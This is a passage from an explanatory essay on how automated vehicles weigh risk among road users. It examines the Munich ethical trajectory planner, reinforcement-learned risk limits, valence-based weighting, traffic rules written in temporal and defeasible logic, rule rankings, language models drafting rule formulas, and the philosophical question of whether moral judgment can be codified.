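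The term can also make everyone worse off. A third trajectory might give all three people a risk of 0.0052, which is worse for each of them, including the cyclist, than passing close. But with equal weights its cost is 0.0052, while the cost of passing close is 0.002 + 0.0033 = 0.0053, so the planner would choose the third trajectory. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. An engineer could prevent it by discarding any trajectory that is worse for everyone than another available trajectory.

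### Discounting the risk of rule-breakers

The responsibility term reduces the weight of some people's safety, which makes it the most contentious part of the planner. Geisslinger and colleagues assign responsibility on three grounds, one of which is breaking traffic rules. For each road user, the planner calculates a reachable set, the area they could physically and lawfully reach by a given moment. If a collision could happen only outside a cyclist's reachable set, the cyclist is responsible for avoiding it.

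Motorised road users also carry a small responsibility however they drive, in proportion to the danger their mass creates. The third ground for responsibility is room for manoeuvre. In a rear-end collision, for example, the driver behind is responsible because they could have avoided it.

In the overtaking example, suppose the close pass would injure the cyclist only if the cyclist broke a rule, and an engineer set *r* to 0.5 for the cyclist. The cyclist's risk then counts half as much in the average. That term is 0.0012 for passing close and 0.0025 for swinging wide. The equality weight must now exceed 0.4 times *w*B, instead of 0.3, for the vehicle to give the cyclist more room.

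This calculation divides the discount by the number of road users, as the average does. The published formula for *J*R does not. With three road users, the cyclist's risk would add a third of its value to the average but the discount would subtract half, so endangering the cyclist would lower this part of the planner's cost. The researchers write that the algorithm should never try to increase a responsible person's risk without any benefit, so they presumably intended the division.

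They give two reasons for the discount. It seems fair that people who create a risk should bear more of it, and the discount may discourage pedestrians from counting on automated vehicles to stop and stepping out in front of them. The second reason is weak. The planner ranks trajectories with a collision below those without one, so a vehicle that can stop safely will stop whatever the value of *r*, and pedestrians could usually still count on that.

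The fairness argument depends on knowing why someone broke the rule. Geisslinger and colleagues accept the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that responsibility can be arbitrarily complicated, and give the example of a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape a pursuer. A child running after a ball is a more common case, and the planner has no data on age. The researchers reply that an algorithm can only use information engineers can reasonably provide. They also keep *r* below 1, so nobody's safety drops out of the calculation completely. That limits the damage from a wrong judgment, but a planner that can't distinguish carelessness from desperation could also leave *r* at zero.

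Applying the principle consistently would also affect the vehicle's own passenger. If the vehicle crosses a solid line to overtake, it is breaking the rule, so the passenger's risk should count for less. But the passenger may have been reading and had no part in the decision.

### What the simulations found

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" version that minimised only the vehicle's own risk and a "standard" version that ignored risk. The ethical version gave its principles equal weight but left out responsibility, because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the vehicle.

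Most risks were close to zero with all three versions, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. Both versions that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The ethical version put about as much risk on the vehicle as the selfish one did, and much less on others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to these vulnerable road users fell by more than the risk to the vehicle rose, though they still faced higher risks because a collision injures them more severely.

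The collisions that occurred in the simulations give less support. Geisslinger and colleagues added up the estimated harm from all of them, and the ethical and selfish versions caused similar amounts to road users outside the vehicle. They attribute the difference from the risk results to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. Both explanations are plausible, but they mean that the clearest evidence of fairness is a reduction in estimated risk, which the planner was designed to reduce. If the model misjudged the danger to cyclists, the risk scores could improve without making cyclists any safer.

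Another problem is that all the estimates come from the vehicle's point of view. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) point out that two road users may be unequally certain about what the other will do. The vehicle may clearly detect a cyclist who does not know it is there, so a pass that the vehicle rates as predictable can surprise the cyclist. Tolksdorf and colleagues also criticise the Munich planner for ignoring differences in severity. This is unfair, because the planner's harm formula gives a cyclist a much larger change in speed than a car in a collision.

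Tolksdorf and colleagues built a planner that estimates each collision risk twice, once from the vehicle's perspective and once from the other road user's. They ran it in 683 scenarios, minimising the risk from the vehicle's perspective, the risk from the others' perspective, or the average of the two. Compared with considering only the vehicle's perspective, averaging raised the vehicle's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk per other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. Considering only the others' perspective did worst overall, because it put the vehicle in considerable danger and often protected the others little better than averaging did.

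The vehicle also became more assertive when others could predict its movements. In one merging scenario, it accelerated into a narrow gap when the other drivers were fairly certain of its path, and waited for a larger gap when they were not. People expect similar behavior from a considerate driver, but the researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand and gave everyone in a scene the same level. A vehicle on the road would have to infer whether a particular cyclist had noticed it, and models for doing so are still at an early stage.

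### Learning to keep risk low

The Munich planner evaluates its formula for every candidate trajectory while driving. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used nearly the same formula during training instead. Their system, EthicAR, learns by reinforcement, trying out actions in simulation and gradually favouring those that earn more reward. It earns reward for speed, progress and smoothness, and separately accumulates a cost that includes average risk, inequality and worst possible harm, but not responsibility.

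Training looks for the driving policy π that earns the most reward *J*(π) while keeping the expected cost *D*(π) below a limit *η*. The algorithm does this by solving:

max over π, min over *λ* ≥ 0 of *J*(π) − *λ*(*D*(π) − *η*)

Here *λ* is the weight of risk against ordinary driving goals. Training raises *λ* while the cost is over the limit and lowers it while the cost is under, so the engineer chooses how much risk is acceptable instead of choosing *λ* directly. The engineer still has to set the weights of the three principles within the cost. The limit applies to an average over many drives, so a policy could meet it and still take an occasional large risk.

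Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, and at first the system learned little from them. Li and Okhrin therefore had it replay the most informative ones more often. They trained it on 1,300 scenarios recorded by Waymo and tested it on 75 others. The table shows the average risks with the strictest limit, alongside a system trained without any risk cost:

| What the training cost included | Risk to the vehicle | Risk to others |
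|---|---|---|
| No risk cost | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Only the vehicle's own risk | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Everyone's risk | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Considering everyone's risk produced the lowest risk for everyone, including the vehicle, and Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving also protects the vehicle itself. This is plausible, since a collision usually involves both parties, but it did not hold at the loosest limit, where the selfish version had the lower risk to the vehicle, at 0.025 against 0.031. The differences between the two versions are also small compared with the variation in the results. The risk to others had a spread of about 0.07 around both averages, which differed by only 0.028.

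The training method seems to have mattered at least as much as the ethics. Li and Okhrin also tested two simpler systems, one without the extra replay and another without a memory of past moments. In five of six comparisons, these systems put others at greater risk when trained to account for everyone's risk than when trained to account only for the vehicle's own. A fairer formula can therefore lead to a vehicle that is more dangerous to others if the system fails to learn from it.

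In one test scene, which resembles the running example, the vehicle was behind a cyclist on a two-way road and the opposite lane was full of traffic. The system trained without a risk cost steered to one side until its path no longer met the cyclist's. This made time-to-collision infinite, and the vehicle tried to squeeze past. EthicAR stayed behind, and the risk to others never rose much above 0.1. This shows that a risk cost can prevent a mistake that time-to-collision doesn't detect. But few people would overtake into oncoming traffic, so the scene doesn't show how long EthicAR would wait if the opposite lane were empty.

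### Claims of different strength

Apart from the responsibility discount, the Munich planner weighs a given amount of risk the same whoever bears it. By contrast, *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) proposes Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a moral claim on how the vehicle behaves. A claim is stronger when the person would suffer a worse injury. Each person also has a "valence", which here means how much weight society thinks their claim should have (in the ADC model, it means whether something counts as good or bad).

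A "moral profile" then settles conflicts between claims. Evans and colleagues describe two profiles. Risk-averse altruism protects the person with the highest valence unless this seriously endangers the passenger. Threshold egoism protects the passenger unless this seriously endangers someone with a higher valence. The researchers call their work a "what if" study and recommend neither profile.

They tested the profiles on a crash dilemma in which the vehicle must hit another car, a young pedestrian or a wall. At 15 m/s, the choices were the opposite of what the names suggest:

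| Profile | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, hitting the wall would seriously endanger the passenger, so the altruistic profile switches to protecting the passenger. The egoistic profile switches to protecting the pedestrian, because hitting the pedestrian would cause a serious injury. At the lower speed, neither collision counts as serious, so both profiles keep their original priorities.

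A drawback of thresholds is that a slight error in estimating a collision speed can make a moral profile switch from protecting one person to protecting another, with very different results. In the overtaking example, the choice also flips at a certain weight, but the two trajectories have equal costs at that point, so a slight error in the weight does little harm by the formula's standard.

For ordinary driving, *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023) turns the valences into weights. The planner multiplies the cost of approaching each road user by that person's weight, so it slows down or leaves more space near someone with a strong claim. If an engineer applied such weights to the total risk in the overtaking example, the vehicle would swing wide only if the cyclist's risk counted more than 2.5 times as much as each of the others'. The planner would need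 no equality term, but someone would have to justify giving the cyclist's risk that much weight.

In the crash example, the valences depended on a person's age and on whether they were a pedestrian or a passenger. The researchers based this ranking on surveys in which people preferred to spare the young and the vulnerable. They acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by age, which might leave only categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

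Using even relevant characteristics can have bad side effects. Evans and colleagues cite an example by the engineer Noah Goodall, in which a vehicle must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet would probably cause less harm, but it would penalise people for protecting themselves. Hitting the rider without one would seem to punish someone for breaking the law. The same problem could arise in ordinary traffic if vehicles passed closer to cyclists with helmets because the harm model assigned them a lower risk. The Munich model avoids this only because it doesn't distinguish between cyclists with and without helmets.

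### Who sets the weights, and who can check them

Geisslinger and colleagues use equal weights as an example and leave the real values open. They argue that all road users should agree on the values through social consensus, and propose studying people's preferences. They also suggest that countries, cultures or even individuals might want different settings. Letting individual passengers choose would conflict with the call for consensus, because a passenger who set the equality weight to zero would shift risk onto cyclists who had no say in it. In surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, participants preferred to buy cars that protected their occupants, which suggests that many passengers would be tempted to do this.

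Agreement on the principles might not settle the weights either. Tolksdorf and colleagues report the criticism, made in a published comment, that the Munich planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The overtaking example shows a mild conflict of this kind, because average risk and equality lead to different trajectories. Geisslinger and colleagues reply that no single principle is enough for an ethical choice, so a planner needs several. That is a good reason to include both average risk and equality, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should have when they conflict.

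Another objection is that some harms can't be traded off against each other on a single scale. The researchers deliberately avoid judging whether death is worse than a lifelong disability. But *H* is the probability of any injury above a certain severity, so in practice the planner treats death, permanent disability and a serious injury that heals as equally bad.

The formula also puts risk on the same scale as comfort and travel time. Below the maximum acceptable risk, saving enough time can outweigh a small increase in the cyclist's risk. People accept such trades whenever they drive to a restaurant instead of staying at home. But an engineer who thinks safety should always come before comfort would need a strict order of priority instead of weights.

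In their 2023 chapter, Evans and colleagues argue that values such as dignity cannot be computed at all. On their view, a vehicle that minimises weighted harm follows restrictions that people chose for moral reasons. The vehicle does not make a moral decision itself, and those people remain responsible for the result. Engineers could accept this view and still use the Munich planner, but they could not regard its lowest-cost trajectory as the right one simply because the formula includes ethical terms. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that perfect solutions will probably never exist and that ethical decision-making can itself go wrong, but they say this should not stop engineers from starting.

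Cyclists and other drivers would also find it hard to know how such a planner treats them. Geisslinger and colleagues answer that an explicit risk limit makes the vehicle's behaviour more transparent. Their published software, in TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning* repository, includes the settings for the ethical, selfish and standard versions. With suitable hardware, anyone can rerun all 2,000 scenarios in about 48 hours.

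That openness helps other researchers more than it helps cyclists. Reading the weights would not reveal how the neural network predicts a cyclist's movements, and a wrong prediction changes every risk in the sum. A manufacturer could also use the same formula with different weights and keep them secret. A cyclist who was passed too closely then could not tell whether the vehicle had estimated the risk wrongly or had estimated it correctly and given it little weight.

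## Writing traffic rules in formal logic and ranking them

The Munich planner gives every consideration a weight, so saving enough time can outweigh a small extra risk to the cyclist. Traffic law mostly does not allow such trade-offs. For example, a driver who crosses a solid line cannot make up for it by braking gently afterwards. Some engineers therefore write traffic rules as logical formulas, which software can evaluate as true or false, and rank them to determine which rule takes priority when two conflict.

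### From a legal sentence to a formula

As translated in *SanDRA* (2025), Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO) require the gap to the vehicle ahead to "generally be large enough" for a driver to stop safely even if that vehicle brakes suddenly. The same paragraph of the StVO limits when a driver may brake hard.

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues turned both parts of this paragraph and seven other motorway rules into formulas. They first collected the relevant passages from the StVO, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and a legal commentary. They then rewrote each rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, which lawyers could check. Next, they defined predicates, statements such as "in the same lane" that are either true or false at any given moment. Finally, they combined the predicates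 into formulas in metric temporal logic, which has operators for time.

In slightly simplified notation, the distance rule becomes:

always (same lane ∧ other vehicle ahead ∧ ¬ cut in during the last 3 s ⟹ safe distance)

The symbols mean "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⟹), and "always" means that the rest of the formula must hold at every moment. The formula gives a driver three seconds to restore the gap after another car cuts in. The sentence in the StVO has no such exception, but without one a driver would break the rule whenever another car squeezed in.

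Each predicate needs a definition. The other vehicle is "ahead" if its rear bumper is further along the road than the front bumper of the car behind. The distance is "safe" if the gap is larger than the RSS formula requires when its allowance for acceleration during the response time is left out. The bigger difference from RSS is in the assumed values. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a response time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the rear car and 10.5 m/s² for the front car. If both are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car covers 6 metres before it responds and 20 while braking, and the front car covers 19 while braking, so the safe gap is 7 metres. The four RSS settings worked through earlier gave between 22 and 73 metres at the same speed, so two engineers could agree on the formula and still differ tenfold on the gap it requires.

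In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff later extended the method to intersections with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

### Numbers for vague words

For the braking rule, the researchers had to define "abruptly" and "without reason". They set the threshold for abrupt braking at 2 m/s². With no vehicle ahead in the lane, braking harder than this counts as unnecessary. Behind another vehicle, a driver who has kept a safe distance may brake up to 2 m/s² harder than that vehicle, and a driver who is already too close may brake as hard as they like.

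Under the formula, only vehicles in the same lane count as a reason to brake, so a driver who brakes at 3 m/s² for a deer breaks the rule. Like the fallen branch on the solid line, the deer is an unlisted exception.

Maierhofer and colleagues argue that traffic law is imprecise because courts have to judge cases with little evidence. Automated vehicles record the traffic around them, so exact rules make sense for them. The lack of evidence explains well why the law doesn't specify the gap in metres, since nobody used to measure it. It explains less well why the law uses a word like "reason", which also lets a court consider circumstances that nobody foresaw.

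A formula can also be precise but wrong. The printed definition of unnecessary braking has the form "if the vehicle is slowing down, then …". In logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its first part is false, so a car cruising at a steady speed would count as braking unnecessarily. The researchers must have meant "and" rather than "if–then", because about 95% of the vehicles they tested passed.

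Another team deliberately kept some of the vagueness. Westhofen and colleagues worked with a carmaker and a law firm on the StVO's motorway rules (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2023). They wrote two formulas for each rule, one to detect certain compliance and one to detect certain violation. In the distance rule, "generally" leaves room for exceptions such as driving in a convoy or setting off in a queue. The compliance formula requires the full distance from every vehicle outside a convoy, while the violation formula covers only those faster than 10 m/s.

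A car driving at 5 m/s just behind another one satisfies neither formula, so the software returns no result. This is reasonable in a test after the drive, when a lawyer can review the unclear cases. A planner has to choose an action during the drive, so an engineer would have to decide beforehand whether it should treat unclear cases as allowed or forbidden.

The team identified more than 160 relevant rules and formalised 111 of them, but only 62% of those completely. The other 38% depended on terms that the team could define only partly or not at all. Fewer than 60 of the more than 600 terms had this problem, and about half of those were vague legal concepts.

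Engineers and lawyers can interpret even a seemingly clear word differently. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of "vehicle". An engineer might train the perception software only on vehicles with wheels on the road, while a lawyer assumes that the word includes rail vehicles. The car could then break the rule near a tram even though the formula is correct.

### How far a rule is from being broken

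Signal temporal logic (STL) gives each trajectory a number, called robustness, that is positive when the trajectory satisfies a rule with some margin and negative when it breaks the rule. This helps a planner choose between two trajectories that both break a rule, which a true-or-false verdict can't do.

Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, set out how to calculate it. For a single condition, robustness is the margin. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, "always" takes the smallest margin over time and "eventually" takes the largest. If a rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance from a cyclist throughout a pass, its robustness is:

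smallest value of (clearance − 1.5) during the pass

Suppose the clearance is 1.9, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.7 metres at four successive moments. The margins are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2, so the robustness is −0.2, which means the car came 20 centimetres too close.

Units matter when "and" joins different kinds of condition. A clearance shortfall of 0.2 metres looks smaller than speeding by 3 km/h, but in centimetres the shortfall is 20 and looks larger.

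Standard robustness also depends only on the worst moment, like the maximum risk in the Munich planner. Halder and colleagues point out that two trajectories can stray equally far across a lane boundary and get the same score, even if one returns to its lane and the other stays out. They therefore add a term for how long the violation lasts. Even within a single rule, an engineer then has to choose a weight that sets how much extra time across the line is as bad as straying further over it.

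### Ranking the rules

Rules conflict, and a planner that has to satisfy all of them may find no trajectory. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a rule hierarchy they used in the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score, with 0 for full compliance. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. These scores are important to Censi and colleagues because they assume that a vehicle will sometimes have to break a rule and should then break it as little as possible.

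The ranking determines how to compare two outcomes. Outcome *x* is at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less.

The cyclist example needs four rules: no collision, enough passing clearance, no crossing of the solid line, and progress. Suppose the vehicle can follow the cyclist, squeeze past within its lane, or cross the line and leave plenty of room. The travel times come from the simulation described at the start, and the other figures are invented:

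| Trajectory | Collision | Missing clearance | Time across the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 s |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 0.6 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 0 | 4 s | 0 |

The planner applies the rules in this order, working through the columns from left to right. None of the options causes a collision, so the first column eliminates nothing. The second eliminates squeezing past the cyclist and the third eliminates crossing the solid line, so the vehicle stays behind the cyclist. If an engineer ranks progress above the solid-line rule, the planner eliminates following, because of the delay, before it checks the solid-line rule, and the vehicle crosses the line.

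Each of these trajectories breaks exactly one rule, so the vehicle chooses the one that breaks the lowest-ranked rule. It would squeeze past the cyclist only if clearance ranked below both the line and progress. Few people would choose that order deliberately, but an engineer could create it by accident when adding rules to a long list.

A rulebook can also leave rules unranked. Suppose clearance ranks above both the line and progress, which are not ranked against each other. Following and crossing are then both better than squeezing past, but neither is better than the other. Censi and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a regulator can fix the priorities that matter and let manufacturers settle details "that we do not care about".

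In the cyclist example, however, people do care about the unranked pair, because the onlookers disagreed about it. Leaving the pair unranked would accurately record that disagreement, but the car still has to follow or cross, so the manufacturer would end up making the choice.

Censi and colleagues tested both orders with a parked vehicle instead of a cyclist. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room. With the order reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

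Another of their tests shows that a ranking can put liability above the severity of a crash, which people may find harder to accept. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and the car cannot stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit at a lower speed. When the researchers ranked avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and had a faster collision with a vehicle coming the wrong way.

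Censi and colleagues write that priorities among rules should come from national regulations after a public debate, not from engineers. Their own rulebooks had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including "do not scare farm animals", in about a dozen priority groups. A dozen groups form 66 pairs, and the public would have to accept which group takes priority in each pair.

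### Strict priority and weights

In the weighted version of the cyclist example, crossing the line saved 17 seconds, so the vehicle crossed if the penalty for each second across it was less than 4.25 points. If the delay had been longer, the vehicle would have crossed despite a higher penalty. A strict ranking doesn't weigh the time saved against the time spent across the line. If the rule against crossing ranks above progress, the vehicle stays behind the cyclist however long the delay. If progress ranks higher, it spends four seconds on the wrong side of the road even to save a tenth of a second.

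Halder and colleagues give a numerical example of this problem. If one trajectory has a violation score of 3.005 on the higher-ranked rule and 100 on the lower-ranked one, and another has 3.006 and 2, the first wins, even though it is only negligibly better on the higher-ranked rule and far worse on the other.

To fix this, they sort violations into bands. Exceeding a speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h might fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 km/h falls into a worse one. If two trajectories fall into the same band for one rule, the next rule decides between them. In their main example, a car comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The rules, in order of priority, cover collision (bands 0 and 1), progress (bands 0 to 6) and lane keeping (bands 0 to 3). The best trajectory passes the vehicle and promptly returns to its lane. A trajectory that stays in the lane ranks lower because it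 makes too little progress.

The bands also allow the researchers to combine the ranking into one number, by giving each rule its own digits in a binary number. With these bands, that amounts to:

*J* = 32 · collision + 4 · progress + lane keeping

The best trajectory scores 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, and the one that stays in its lane scores 0 + 20 + 0 = 20. The worst score for lane keeping is 3, which is less than one step of progress, so lane keeping can only break ties. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, similarly scores violations with powers of two. In its example, a collision adds 8 points and too little clearance on the right adds 1, for a total of 9.

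Once violations are grouped into bands, a strict ranking is equivalent to a weighted sum whose weights are so far apart that lower-ranked rules can never outweigh higher-ranked ones. Halder and colleagues prefer to start from a ranking because weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. It is also easier to debate whether safety should come before obeying a solid line than whether a second across the line is worth 4.25 points.

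But the bands bring back some of the difficulty of choosing weights. Suppose the rule on making progress ranks above the rule against crossing the line, and delays of less than ten seconds fall into the lowest band. The vehicle would cross to save 17 seconds but not to save nine. Whoever chose ten seconds decided how long a wait justifies crossing, much as whoever chose the weight did.

### Exceptions that are not violations

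In a rulebook, crossing the line to pass a cyclist is still a violation, but the vehicle commits it to satisfy a higher-ranked rule. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) treats such a crossing the same way. It describes how a human driver stuck behind an obstacle waits, checks the opposite lane and crosses the continuous line, which strictly speaking breaks the law. The paper aimed to let a computer make the same decision.

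Often, though, the law makes an exception. Britain's Rule 129 permits drivers to cross the line to pass a slow bicycle, so a driver who does this breaks no rule. People in the white-line experiments also blamed drivers less when crossing was lawful.

Deontic logic can express the difference because it has separate operators for what is obligatory (O), forbidden (F) and permitted (P). Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, print a German overtaking rule encoded as a prohibition in Prolog, a programming language for logic. In ordinary words, it reads:

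F(driver overtakes vehicle) if:

- both are in lane 1
- lane 2 is beside lane 1 and carries oncoming traffic
- a solid white line separates the two lanes
- the driver would overtake by using lane 2

The last condition limits the ban to overtaking in the oncoming lane. A driver may pass a bicycle without touching the line if they keep a sufficient distance, as a German court decision cited in the same study confirms.

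Defeasible logic adds exceptions. A defeasible rule holds unless a recognised exception applies, and a priority between the rules settles the conflict. The British rule could look like this:

*r*₁: solid line ⇒ F(cross)

*r*₂: solid line, bicycle ahead at 10 mph or less, road clear, crossing necessary ⇒ P(cross)

*r*₂ > *r*₁

Behind a bicycle at 12 mph, only *r*₁ applies, so crossing is forbidden. At 10 mph, both rules apply, but *r*₂ overrides *r*₁, so crossing is permitted. If a police officer signals the driver to wait, an engineer can add a third rule that overrides *r*₂ without changing the first two. In ordinary logic, the engineer would have to rewrite *r*₁ for every new exception.

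A permission still leaves the decision open. *Algorithmic Ethics* makes this point about assertive driving, which it models as a permission to stop driving defensively in certain conditions. A car with this permission may still wait for a perfect gap. Similarly, *r*₂ makes it lawful to pass the cyclist but gives no reason to do so, so the planner still needs a cost function or a ranking to decide whether the time saved is worth it. The conditions "road clear" and "necessary" also need definitions, as "safe" did.

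### How often human drivers break the formulas

Once a rule is a formula, software can check thousands of drivers against it. Maierhofer and colleagues did this for more than 2,500 vehicles in highD, a set of drone recordings from German motorways:

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.92% |
| Speed limits | 77.92% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.93% |
| No illegal passing on the right | 99.17% |
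| No obstruction of traffic flow | 99.79% |
| All rules together | 36.56% |

No driver broke the rules on stopping, reversing and making room for emergency vehicles, but only because those situations never arose. Nearly two thirds of the drivers broke at least one of the other rules within a few seconds of driving.

An engineer could conclude that the drivers were careless or that the formulas are too strict. The distance rule gives some support to both conclusions. When both vehicles travel at 30 m/s (67 mph), the rule is lenient. It requires a gap of only 11 metres because it assumes a response time of 0.3 seconds, which no human driver can rely on. But a car at 35 m/s approaching one at 25 m/s needs a gap of 42 metres. A driver who closes in to 35 metres and then changes lanes breaks the rule, because the formula makes no exception for a danger that is about to disappear.

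The speed rule has no tolerance either, so a driver who exceeds the limit by 1 km/h fails in the same way as one who exceeds it by 40 km/h. The percentages would be more informative with a measure of robustness.

Surprisingly, the table also shows that hardly any drivers broke more than one rule. The violation rates for the five rules add up to 65.3%, and 63.4% of drivers broke at least one. If some drivers were simply careless, those who followed too closely should often have been speeding as well. Traffic may explain why they weren't, because a driver in a dense queue can follow too closely but can't speed, while a driver on an empty road can speed but has no car to follow. Violations recorded over a few seconds may therefore depend more on the traffic than on the driver's character.

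*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior on the Basis of Given Traffic Rules* (2022), which also compares recorded driving with traffic rules, concludes that automated vehicles need knowledge of human behaviour as well as fixed rules to drive more flexibly. Maierhofer and colleagues, however, argue that an automated vehicle can obey the rules without disrupting traffic because it reacts faster than a person. This is plausible for following distance, but faster reactions don't prevent the disruption a car causes by keeping to the speed limit when other drivers exceed it.

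Frequent violations are weak evidence that a rule is wrong. People can approve of a speed limit and still exceed it when they are late, just as they approved of cars that minimise casualties but did not want to buy one.

### Language models that draft the rules

Formalising law by hand is slow and must be redone for every country and amendment, so researchers have used language models to write the formulas.

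Zin and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line. One of them requires a driver to abandon an overtaking manoeuvre if a solid line begins before it is complete and the driver could finish only by using the other lane. The researchers compared three methods and judged each translation themselves:

| Method | Correct | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in simplified, more formal English, with 19 examples | 11 of 20 | 45% |
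| Rules in ordinary English, with 19 examples | 12 of 20 | 40% |
| Rules in ordinary English, with instructions for four steps of reasoning | 15 of 20 | 25% |

In the four-step method, the model first identifies who does what and whether it is allowed, then describes the scene, including facts the rule assumes, and then writes the formula and an explanation. This method got four more rules right and one more wrong than the other method that used ordinary English. With so few rules, chance could easily produce that difference.

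Some of the errors would be hard to notice. One translation changed "or" to "and" when describing a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left. All three methods failed on a rule that matters for the cyclist example: if a lane is too narrow to overtake without crossing the solid line, the driver must not begin to overtake. The model did not connect the narrow lane with the ban on overtaking.

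Even a correct translation was not always ready for use. The model often wrote predicates such as "safe distance" without defining them in metres, and it did not rank conflicting rules consistently. When people formalize traffic rules, setting these thresholds and rankings takes up most of the work.

A vehicle also has to find the rules that apply to its situation. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, split Chinese traffic law into 310 provisions and used a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to match each one to labels for features such as road type, weather and traffic. Without further training, the model found 96% of the correct labels, but about four in five of the labels it chose were wrong. For example, it tended to match any provision that mentioned traffic lights to intersections, even if the text did not specify an intersection. The researchers then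 trained a short set of cues for each label. The model still found 95% of the correct labels, and the share of its chosen labels that were wrong fell to about a quarter.

Both studies used models far from today's best, so current models would probably make fewer mistakes. But better models would not solve the threshold problem, because the law does not contain the missing numbers. A model could propose 7 metres or 73, and someone would still have to justify the choice.

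In *SanDRA*, a language model proposes the vehicle's next action, and the software checks it against formulas that experts have already written. The system keeps the rules out of the model's instructions because the model might interpret them ambiguously.

People would have to check any formulas that a model drafts, and they may not be good at it. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether sets of STL rules for a simple game of capture the flag would keep a player safe and let it complete its task. The participants were right 45% of the time on average. They also tended to approve the rules, which made them better at recognising valid ones and worse at catching faulty ones.

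Halder and colleagues respond that, in practice, experts write the formulas or software derives them from data. That does little to help a regulator who has to approve the formulas, and the experts who published the braking rule missed the error in it. A lawyer can read the plain-language version that Maierhofer and colleagues wrote for each rule, but can't tell from it whether the formula matches.

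Running a formula on examples is a better check than reading it. Westhofen and colleagues tested 26 of their rules on simulated scenes, some in which a vehicle obeyed the rule and others in which it broke the rule. The printed braking formula would have failed such a test because it would have flagged a car driving at a steady speed.

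## Whether context-dependent judgment can be written as rules

Even if a formula passes every test, the car may later encounter a case that nobody thought to test, such as the fallen branch on the solid line or the deer that makes a driver brake hard. Engineers could add an exception for each case, but whether they could ever finish the list depends on whether a finite set of rules can capture correct moral judgment, which is the question of codifiability.

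Some philosophers think that it can't. Applied to automated vehicles, their argument runs as follows:

1. Which features of a situation matter, and in which direction, varies from case to case.
2. No finite set of rules fixed beforehand settles this for every case.
3. A planner can act only on what people fixed, or what it learned, beforehand.
4. Some correct judgments will therefore escape any planner.

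Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used a version of this argument against autonomous weapons in 2015. According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015), they spent little time on the premise about machines because it seemed obvious to them that a robot needs step-by-step instructions.

That premise seems true in traffic. If a cyclist stops, turns round and holds up a hand, the planner's response depends on weights, constraints and network settings that existed before the trip began. But a human driver's response also depends on what the driver has already learned, so the premise proves less than it seems to. If people can judge such cases correctly, a defender of the argument has to identify what people have that a machine could not acquire. Purves and colleagues mention candidates including consciousness and practical wisdom, without choosing between them.

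The conclusion is also weaker than it sounds, because it includes no estimate of how many judgments the rules will fail to capture. It would be true even if a planner misjudged only one situation in a billion miles.

### Reasons that change sides

The first premise comes from moral particularism, whose best-known defender is Jonathan Dancy. In its strongest form, particularism is the view that there are no defensible moral principles. Its opponents, the generalists, hold that rational moral judgment depends on principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* puts the holism of reasons at the core of particularism. This is the doctrine that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another.

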